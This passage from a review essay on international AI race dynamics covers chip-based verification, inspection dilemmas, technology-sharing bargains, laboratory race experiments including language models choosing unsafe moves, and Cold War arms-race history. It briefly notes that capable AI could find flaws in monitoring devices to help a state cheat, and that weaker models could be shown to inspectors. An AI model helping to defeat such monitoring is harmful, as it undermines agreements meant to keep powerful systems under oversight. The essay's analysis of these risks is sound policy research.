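Fudenberg and Koh found that a truce can become unworkable if developers keep hidden models for internal use. Chip monitoring covers the training of these models even if they are never released. It works less well for a model that already exists, since a state could copy it and run it elsewhere on far fewer chips. A developer might also give inspectors a weaker model to test. Some chips can confirm that the tested model is identical to the one in use without revealing its contents, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a determined state.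 This check also cannot rule out the existence of other models.

Capable AI could help a state cheat on an agreement by finding flaws in monitoring devices or developing another way to make chips. It could also replace human researchers, so that fewer people knew about a violation and could report it. But AI could also help with verification. A system that both states trusted could examine secret code and report only whether it broke the rules. Each state would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the system, which AI developers cannot yet guarantee.

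### When inspection helps an attacker

Inspectors who can find a violation may also learn things that would help their government to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other monitors it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- Monitoring must reveal enough to deter the first state from arming.
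- It must not reveal so much that the second state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement.

Gan's numbers can illustrate the conflict. Suppose the agreement is worth 2.5 to the inspecting state, and attacking a rival it knows nothing about is worth 1. Deterring the rival from cheating takes at least a 32% chance of detection. If every ten percentage points of detection raise the value of an attack by 0.3, the rival is safe from attack up to a 50% chance of detection, so any level between 32% and 50% satisfies both states. If they raise it by 0.5, attacking becomes the better choice above 30%, before detection is likely enough to deter cheating, so no level of inspection satisfies both states.

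Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, states could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat, by increasing monitoring until it worked. Unlike Gan, they treat the cost of monitoring as negligible. Where a state can already see enough by spying, no inspections are needed and the conflict doesn't arise.

Their cases include Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the 2003 invasion.

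Inspection is most dangerous at sites that hold other secrets. A data centre may store the weights of a country's best models, which contain everything the models have learned, and may also run software for its army. Inspectors would see the layout of the centre's power supply and cooling, which would help a saboteur. A government that feared the kind of sabotage Hendrycks and colleagues describe would therefore have reason to keep inspectors out.

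Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 military technologies and found that two features matter for whether states agree to limit them: how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the technology is used. States almost never agreed to limit widespread technologies whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. They did reach agreements on nuclear technology, whose civilian and military uses look similar but which relatively few facilities employ.

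AI software seems to resemble cyber weapons, since the same model can write business software or attack a network, and both companies and armies use it widely. Advanced chips are more like nuclear technology because they come from a few factories and are concentrated in large data centres. An agreement on the number and location of chips should therefore be easier to reach than one on what models may do.

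#### Designs that reveal less

Connection limits avoid much of the problem because inspectors don't need to see any code. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests another option, which is to inspect only a random sample of chips or racks for signs of tampering. If an operator had tampered with 1% of a large number of racks, inspecting a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided that inspectors could recognise the tampering. The proposal is partly a response to the American pharmaceutical industry, which opposed inspections for biological weapons in the 1990s because it feared for its trade secrets.

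A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secure processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor checks the chip's activity and reports only whether it complies. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that even a military data centre could use such devices while cut off from outside networks, releasing only short statements of compliance. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

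Each side would need to be sure that the other had not built a secret way into the device. If the device could also switch chips off, a rival that gained control of it could disable a country's AI without a military attack. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. FlexHEGs also don't help against a secret data centre that has none installed.

These designs hide what the chips are computing better than they hide the data centre's location. This may be acceptable for the largest data centres, because satellites already show where they are.

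### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might instead offer a laggard a benefit that the laggard would lose if it raced. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In their model, two states can fund research that sometimes yields a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. One of the discoveries will produce transformative AI, but nobody knows which. Transformative AI brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.

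Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. There are also fewer accidents, because only one state is experimenting.

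#### How large the gap can be

When ordinary AI advances bring small benefits, a large enough gap between the leader and the laggard prevents a race, because the laggard either accepts the bargain or gives up on its own. When the benefits are moderate and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the gap must be neither too small nor too large. In one example, both states accept the bargain only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it prefers to keep its discoveries.

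Higher stakes can make the bargain possible. In the same example, if the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses to share at any gap because it has less to fear from a race. The bargain also fails at every gap if ordinary advances are very profitable. This seriously limits its use for AI, since developers can sell each improvement long before anyone reaches transformative AI.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race is often less reliable than sharing technology with it. The laggard falls further behind while it takes the money, until the leader no longer needs to pay. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still has a chance. A single large payment doesn't help, because the laggard could take it and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race. In some cases, however, only payments work.

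#### Why it can work without verification

Stafford and Trager consider the case where the leader cannot see the laggard's research at all. A laggard that cheats must fund its own research, even though the leader would give it older discoveries for free. It cannot make much use of its secret discoveries without revealing that it cheated, and an accident would also expose it. Cheating therefore offers little except a chance of reaching transformative AI first. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely or severe, the laggard does better to keep the deal. If transformative AI is close, the laggard may cheat, and a leader that expects this will not share its discoveries.

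They also consider a laggard that cannot see whether the leader is holding back discoveries. In this case, the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, however many it has made. A leader that averages one discovery every five periods could share one every five periods. Bad luck can still end the deal, because a leader that finds nothing for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

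Each version of the model removes monitoring for only one of the two states, so the results do not show that the bargain would survive if neither could monitor the other. The model also omits the laggard's option to attack before the leader finishes. A state that expected the winner to threaten its survival would gain little from older technology, and might already be able to copy much of it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest historical parallel. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Several were close enough to building a bomb to demand something in return, and the final text of 1968 included an obligation to share the technology. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some studies link civilian nuclear assistance to a greater likelihood that the recipient will seek weapons. The treaty relies on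 inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so it is evidence that states will trade restraint for technology, but not that they will do so without verification.

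## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

In an experiment, researchers can compare what game theory predicts rational actors would do with what people do when their pay depends on the result. They can also change one feature of a rivalry at a time.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5 and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

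A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe steps multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only the winner faced this risk, whereas the catastrophe in most models of AI races is shared.

The table shows the average number of points for players who make the same choice in every round.

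| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 10%, the game is a deadlock, because two unsafe players do slightly better than two safe ones. The other two versions are trust games, in which a player should be safe only if the rival is likely enough to be safe too. That probability must exceed 68% when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 3% when it is 90%.

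In the main analysis, which covers 338 participants in 172 pairs, players took unsafe steps 56% of the time at both risk levels. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the higher risk would make people act more safely, and that people's appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they took unsafe steps. The data supported neither prediction.

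One possible reason for the first failure is that players could mix safe and unsafe steps, so a single unsafe step carried little risk. In a nine-round race against a rival who was always safe, one unsafe step was enough to win. That step carried a 10% risk of a setback if the maximum risk was 90%, and a 7% risk if the maximum was 60%.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its members acted unsafely 64% of the time, which suggests that a large enough change in risk does matter. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, and the difference in behavior was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and partners' influence on each other.

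#### Copying the rival and falling behind

The main findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions failed. The strongest predictor of an unsafe step was an unsafe step by the rival in the previous round. Its coefficient was about 0.6, which nearly doubled the odds, so a player who would otherwise have been unsafe half the time would be unsafe about 65% of the time. In the type of analysis the researchers had originally planned, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

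This pattern fits the idea that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another. But Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the association as cause and effect, because the rival's last step was partly a response to the player's own earlier steps.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that laggards gamble, is weaker and only tentative. In one full specification, players who were further behind were more likely to be unsafe, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 significance threshold. When the researchers left out each player's first choice, the p-value rose to 0.113. The estimate applies only after a round in which both players were safe. After a round in which the player had been unsafe, the same coefficients imply that players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe.

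### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), seven language models played the same game. The table shows how often each population was unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Population | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

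GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but chose its moves differently. The rival's last step was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but among the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did. Each model's play was also less varied than that of the human sample. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

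Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 almost always took unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never did when it was 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe steps fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at all three risk levels.

The wording of the prompt had a larger effect. Pham and colleagues told models that the executive they represented had one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to unsafe play.

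It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore produce a plausible series of moves without keeping track of the race.

These results do not show what an AI system would advise a government or a company to do, because the models were not asked for advice. They chose moves in a short game, mostly against copies of themselves. Five of the seven are small models built for speed and low cost. The results still give a reason for caution, since officials who described their government as bold might get bolder advice than officials who described it as careful. They also suggest that researchers shouldn't substitute language models for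 people when studying races.

### Striking first out of fear

Fear or greed could lead a player to take an unsafe step in the AI race. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) introduced the preemptive strike game in *Preemptive strike* to study attacks made out of fear. Nobody can gain money by attacking in this game, which removes greed as a motive.

In one laboratory game, two strangers each receive 1,500 yen and can press a button at any time in the next 60 seconds. If neither presses it, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, costs the other player 1,000 yen and removes the other's ability to strike back. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) reports that almost half of the players in the original experiment attacked. When only one player had a working button, and so had nothing to fear, only 1 in 26 attacked. This comparison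 separates fear from spite, the wish to leave the other player worse off.

In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic calls staying passive the choice that maximises benefit and sees no reasonable ground for expecting an attack. That is true if both players are known to be rational and to care only about money. But if two attackers are equally likely to strike first, holding back pays only when the chance that the other player attacks is below 18%. Almost half of the players attacked, so attacking was the better choice, and the players' fear was justified, though only because so many others were afraid too.

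The stakes were lower in the 2017 experiment. Each of 176 Japanese students received 1,000 yen and could lose 500, so attacking was the better choice only if more than 33% of students attacked, up from the limit in the earlier experiment. Only 19% did, which made holding back the better choice. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the result fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited matters most when an actor has a lot to lose. The students were no more likely to attack a member of another group than a member of their own, though the groups were based only on which of two painters they preferred.

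Fear explains only some attacks. *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* repeated the comparison and found that 57% of participants attacked when both players could attack, while 32% attacked when they had nothing to fear. The threat therefore accounted for less than half of the attacks in that experiment.

*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* also gave players a second button that protected them. When both players could attack, 13% now did so and 46% chose protection. In *War or Peace?*, which used American, Chinese and Japanese participants, more than half of the attackers in each country switched to a defensive button when they had one.

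These results support Mazarr's advice to protect data centres so that neither side needs to strike first. But the defensive button only limited a player's losses, whereas a protected AI project could still win a decisive advantage.

Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) found in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that attacks were most common when a group of three faced one person. They had expected players to attack most when facing a group, because groups seem more threatening. Having an advantage may therefore encourage attacks as much as fear does, which the next experiment tested more directly.

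### Arms races and the balance of power

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, let pairs of students build up weapons before deciding whether to strike. The 228 participants earned money from lotteries over 12 rounds. In each round, a player could spend A$1 on a "token", the researchers' stand-in for a rocket, and A$1.50 to strike. If either player struck, the one with fewer tokens lost all earlier lottery earnings and 90% of later ones. If both had the same number, both suffered this loss.

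Striking never brought a profit, so in theory purely self-interested players would buy no rockets and never strike. The table shows how many pairs ended in a strike under four sets of rules.

| Rules | Pairs with a strike |
|---|---|
| Each player sees the other's rockets | 45% |
| Rockets are hidden | 10% |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 70% |
| One player starts ahead, but the two can trade | 27% |

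When rockets were visible, nobody struck an equally armed rival, which would have destroyed both players. But in 13 of the 17 pairs where one player got ahead, the stronger player struck, usually at once. The small head start in the third version made peace even harder. Most strikes there came when the gap was only half a rocket, while most of the peaceful pairs had a gap of at least one and a half, which the weaker player could not close in a single round.

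Of those who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82% said they wanted security and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. A rival who saw only the rockets could not tell these motives apart.

Hiding the rockets made strikes rare because an attacker who turned out to be weaker would destroy itself. In 16 pairs, one player had more rockets without knowing it, and none of these pairs ended in a strike. Players still spent about as much on weapons as before.

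This agrees with Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection can help an attacker as well as deter a cheater. But the game's rules exaggerate the benefit of secrecy for AI. Sabotaging a stronger rival's data centre would not automatically destroy the attacker's own project. Knowing a rival's strength could also reassure an AI developer that it had time to be careful, whereas rockets in the game were useful only for a strike.

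In the version with trade, players who agreed how to split A$7 received their shares instead of their lottery earnings for that round, which were always less than A$7 combined. Most split the money equally. A strike ended these bargains. Conflict was less common in this version, which suggests that rivals are less likely to attack when they would lose valuable trade, though restrictions on selling chips to a rival remove some of that trade.

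The prospect of a more destructive war may also keep the peace. *The Costs of Conflict* compared games in which the damage from fighting grew with the players' weapons with games in which it did not. Cooperation was nearly a third higher when more weapons meant more damage.

### Attacking a rising rival

Players in the games above had no money to gain from a strike. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested the commitment problem, in which a declining state can gain by attacking before its rival grows stronger.

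A rising player and a declining player bargained over 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player could accept it or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage but only 30% in the second.

Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage and had no reason to keep a promise about the second, so the theory predicts war. In a second version, the declining player's initial chance of winning was 70%, so fighting was worth 9 tokens, which the rising player could match. In a third version, the rising player could make a binding offer for both stages.

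| Version | Theory | Declining players who attacked early |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning at first | War | 57% |
| 70% chance of winning at first | Peace | 41% |
| 80% chance, with a binding offer | Peace | 44% |

The differences match the direction Fearon and Powell predicted but are much smaller than the theory implies. In the first version, many declining players accepted peace, perhaps because they preferred a guaranteed 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11 on average. In the second version, a quarter of declining players fought even when the rising player offered all 10 tokens in the first stage.

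Binding offers did not guarantee peace, partly because the rising players often offered too little. In 42% of cases they offered fewer than 11 tokens in total, and the declining player then attacked 60% of the time. When they offered at least 11, the declining player attacked 32% of the time. A country that can credibly limit its future power may still fail to prevent an attack if it offers too little. Non-binding promises had no measurable effect, but free conversation between the players before each round made war less likely.

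### Simulation games

In a simulation game, players act out a scenario with many more choices than a laboratory experiment allows. One of the longest-running games on AI is Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of the game's three senior facilitators. Recurring themes included fragile international agreements, the importance of cybersecurity, and unexpected crises that changed the course of AI development.

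A simulation game like Intelligence Rising can reveal moves that a simple model leaves out, but it cannot show how likely they are. Its designers decide what AI will be able to do, how much racing increases the danger and what a player can gain by breaking an agreement. Researchers can change one of these rules in a laboratory game and compare the results, whereas the account of Intelligence Rising relies on what a few people noticed and remembered.

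The game's purpose also affects its results. Its designers want to explore possible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic and existential risks, so the game has to include such risks. If players race and disaster follows, this shows that racing is dangerous under the game's rules. The players' decisions are better evidence of how people behave under pressure, but only if the players believe the rules are realistic. The facilitators also answered a question about what policymakers need to know, which is more likely to elicit warnings than accounts of games where little went wrong.

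### How well the models predict behaviour

The experiments agree better with the models about which conditions cause conflict than about how much conflict there will be.

| Prediction | Evidence from experiments |
|---|---|
| **Fear can make an actor attack without hope of gain** | Supported, though some players also attack when they have nothing to fear |
| **Hostile conduct provokes more of it** | Supported by a correlation in the AI race |
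| **Laggards take more risks** | Weak and sensitive to the method of analysis |
| **Greater danger makes racing less common** | Contradicted between maximum risks of 60% and 90% |
| **Hiding capabilities can prevent conflict** | Supported where attacking a stronger rival is suicidal |
| **A large shift in power leads to preventive attack** | Supported, but the effect is smaller than predicted |

The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han built for their race fails most clearly in predicting how people respond to the size of the risk. According to Pham and colleagues, it predicts 98% unsafe play at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%, but unsafe play among people stayed at 56%. The model fits the data better if its players copy successful strategies only weakly and often change strategy at random. With these changes, it describes behaviour better but is less useful for predicting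 the effect of a change in risk.

None of these experiments tests what happens when racing by one side might cause a disaster for both. Abraham and colleagues expect a larger shared catastrophe to favour restraint, while Tan expects it to leave the incentive to deploy unchanged. The closest evidence comes from players with visible rockets, who never struck an equally armed rival. But those players knew that a strike would destroy them both, whereas AI developers disagree about whether a disaster would happen.

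Small stakes make it hard to apply the results to governments. The bonus in the AI race was at most £5, and students in the rocket experiment earned about A$31.50 on average. Someone with only a few pounds at stake may gamble for excitement or attack out of curiosity. Leaders facing a real disaster could be more careful, but they could also be more afraid of losing, and an experiment with small payments cannot show which effect is stronger.

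The participants were also mostly students or people who take part in online studies. They usually decided alone, within minutes, and against a stranger they would never meet. Governments and companies, by contrast, have specialist advisers, long histories with their rivals and internal disputes about what to do. The rates of attack in these games are therefore a poor guide to the chance of a strike on an AI project. Differences in those rates between versions of the same game are more useful, because the same kinds of people played each version.

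## What past arms races show

Unlike the experiments, past arms races involved leaders who believed their country's survival was at stake. Historians can also compare those leaders' beliefs with records that have since come to light. The first three cases below are famous because someone misjudged a rival badly, so they are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen.

### The German atomic bomb

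In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the University of Chicago's part of the American atomic project, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. According to *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015), Compton had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew as much as he did. The warning also suited Compton, who wanted the American programme to move faster, though Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine.

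German scientists did know about as much. But around the same time Germany decided not to prioritize a bomb, because it would take an immense effort and nobody else seemed likely to succeed either. Compton expected the Germans to do what he would have done, and the Germans expected the Americans to find the job as impractical as they had.

The Allies learned only slowly that Germany had no bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Its agents could easily follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of the factories that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. That November, Alsos, an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories,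 found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called this evidence "irrefutable", in a passage that the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reproduces. Wellerstein notes that at the time even Goudsmit wanted further confirmation, which came in the spring of 1945.

The American decision to build the bomb in 1942 was rational even on such weak evidence. Suppose a German monopoly would have meant a loss of 100 for the Allies, and building a bomb that cancelled this loss took resources worth 5. The project was then worthwhile as long as a German bomb was more than 5% likely. Restraint would also have gained the Allies nothing, since they were already at war with Germany, which could not have responded to a pause it did not know about.

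By the end of 1944 this reason no longer applied, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos who left as a result. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that others stayed because they were curious about the science, hoped to end the war with Japan, or feared harming their careers. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves 1945) gives the bomb's purpose as a quicker victory and a safer future under continued American leadership. The project could still be rational for the US government, but its aims were now different from those that had persuaded many of its scientists to join.

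American intelligence then made the opposite mistake and underestimated the Soviet Union. Houghton, a historian of atomic intelligence, describes a consensus that 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev soon boasted of mass-producing ICBMs. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that would leave their bombers exposed to a surprise attack.

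*Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, compares an official American estimate from early 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Middle of | Actual launchers | US Air Force estimate | Estimate of the intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1960** | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| **1961** | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| **1962** | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
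| **1963** | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The main error was to assume that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM widely. That missile worked well in tests but was too cumbersome to be a good weapon, and Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better one. Analysts found hardly any launch sites, but they could explain this by the large areas their spy planes had not photographed. British analysts had much the same raw information and made more accurate estimates for ICBMs, though less accurate ones for shorter-range missiles, so the errors came from assumptions as well as missing data.

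Interests shaped the estimates too. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, predicted the largest one, while the Army and Navy predicted much smaller ones. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, published by the U.S. State Department, called its projections "highly tentative", but politicians and newspapers were less careful. A talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but that the Soviet surge in rocketry caused it.

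Better evidence might have arrived sooner if President Eisenhower had not stopped spy flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms agreement. In August 1960 the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 spy flights combined. The following spring a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, published by the U.S. State Department). The Air Force still estimated about 50 for the middle of that year.

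By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. If there had been ten more missile complexes scattered at random, the chance that all ten lay in the other half would have been about one in a thousand. A single hidden complex would have had an even chance of being missed. A search can therefore rule out a large secret force long before it can rule out a small one, which is why Groves had more reason to keep doubting in 1944 than the Air Force had in 1961.

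#### What the United States built

While the missile gap still seemed real, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once. Some insurance was reasonable, because the 1960 estimates implied that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Missiles hidden in submarines would have protected the country's ability to retaliate whether or not the estimates were right.

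The case for building on the same scale became much weaker after September 1961, because the gap favoured the United States. The new estimate correctly predicted 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, when there were 91. Yet by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers on land and 656 launchers on submarines, according to the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) by Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. He defended planning for the "worst plausible case", but conceded that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal.

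McNamara also saw the danger in worst-case planning. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he warned that a heavy American missile defence would push the Soviet Union to build more missiles to overcome it. If both sides plan for the worst, each can end up arming against weapons the other builds only in response.

Khrushchev's bluff also hurt the Soviet Union. It won the country a few years of prestige and some leverage in the dispute over Berlin, but it helped provoke an American build-up that the Soviet Union then spent years trying to match.

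### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and it destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In April 1972 countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons. Britain's original draft had provided for inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union took them out.

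According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union decided to expand its programme massively at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 or 50 research and production facilities. If ordered to prepare for war, seven or eight of its plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year.

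Western governments learned the scale of the violation only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet laboratory, defected to Britain. The programme was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. American and British officials raised the programme with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. But Russia never opened its three main military laboratories to outsiders, so nobody abroad knows whether the work fully stopped.

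Detection therefore took about seventeen years. During that time the United States kept to the agreement, and the Soviet Union exploited its compliance. Even so, the American choice to comply looks rational both before and after the discovery. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and it had given up its biological weapons before the treaty, so its restraint had never depended on Soviet honesty. Neither the United States nor Britain restarted a biological weapons programme after 1989. The outcome might have been much worse if the weapons had been decisive, or if a war had broken out in Europe, where Leitenberg thinks the Soviet Union would have used them.

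It is harder to judge whether the Soviet choice was rational, because its purpose remains unclear. Without inspections, the Soviet Union was unlikely to be caught cheating, so by the test for secret violations even a small military gain could have justified the programme. But the known delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and the Soviet Union gave up the benefits of a ban that its main rival was observing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) adds a domestic motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists used the promise of new weapons to win support for genetic engineering. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote a 900-page history of the programme and still could not settle why the Soviet Union had wanted it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological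 Weapons Program*.

The United States may also have given Soviet leaders a reason to doubt its restraint. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that a secret American programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the deception until early 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision.

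### Do arms races lead to war?

Single cases cannot show whether arming makes war more likely in general. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965:

| | Disputes | Ended in war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After an arms race** | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| **Without an arms race** | 71 | 3 | 4% |

Much of this contrast comes from how Wallace counted. His data include each world war many times, once for each pair of great powers that fought each other. Paul Diehl redid the count in 1983, treating each war as a single event and measuring arms build-ups differently. In his count, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up led to war, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such build-up before them.

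Susan Sample tried to settle the disagreement in the late 1990s by testing both measures and controlling for other causes of war. She found that disputes were more likely to escalate when both sides had been arming, but this link largely disappeared after 1945. Nuclear weapons may explain the change, since they made war between the strongest states far more destructive.

All these studies looked only at disputes, which creates a selection problem. An arms race that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes would never enter the data. Suppose that 100 pairs of rivals arm and 100 do not. The armed pairs have 20 disputes, of which 10 become wars, and the others have 80 disputes, of which 16 become wars. Disputes between armed rivals are then more than twice as likely to escalate (50% against 20%), although arming has reduced the number of wars.

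Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison dealt with this in 2005 by starting from a list of rival states, whether or not they had a dispute. They counted it as an arms race when both rivals increased military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for three years. Rivals in arms races still had more disputes and wars.

This makes it unlikely that arms races usually keep the peace, but it does not prove that they cause war. Governments arm when they expect to fight, so the same quarrel can lead to both the weapons and the war. Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl later found the link mainly in rivalries that were already long-running, which supports this explanation.

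### When arming is the best choice

Charles Glaser argued in 2004 that a state's decision to arm should be judged by whether restraint would have made the state safer, not by whether arms races correlate with war. A state facing a dangerous rival may have no better option than to arm, and war may follow anyway because the rival was dangerous. Glaser calls arming rational if it was the best available response to the state's circumstances, and suboptimal otherwise.

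Glaser gives Germany's naval build-up before the First World War as one example of suboptimal arming. Germany could not outbuild Britain, and the attempt pushed Britain towards France and Russia. Another of his examples is the American decision in the late 1960s to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Once the Soviet Union did the same, each side could hope to destroy several enemy missiles with one of its own, which made America's land-based missiles more vulnerable.

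This approach doesn't require choosing between the spiral model and its opposite in general, because either can be right for a particular rival. Its weakness is that someone has to judge what would have happened under a policy nobody tried, and hindsight makes restraint look safer when the rival turns out to have been weak. A fair assessment uses only what leaders knew or could have found out. By that standard, the American bomb project of 1942 was rational, and so was some insurance against Soviet missiles in 1958. The size of the American build-up after 1961 is much harder to defend.

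### Why some agreements held

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It would have put an international body in charge of all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. According to one, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. According to others, the plan failed because of secrecy, domestic politics and the growing hostility of the early Cold War.

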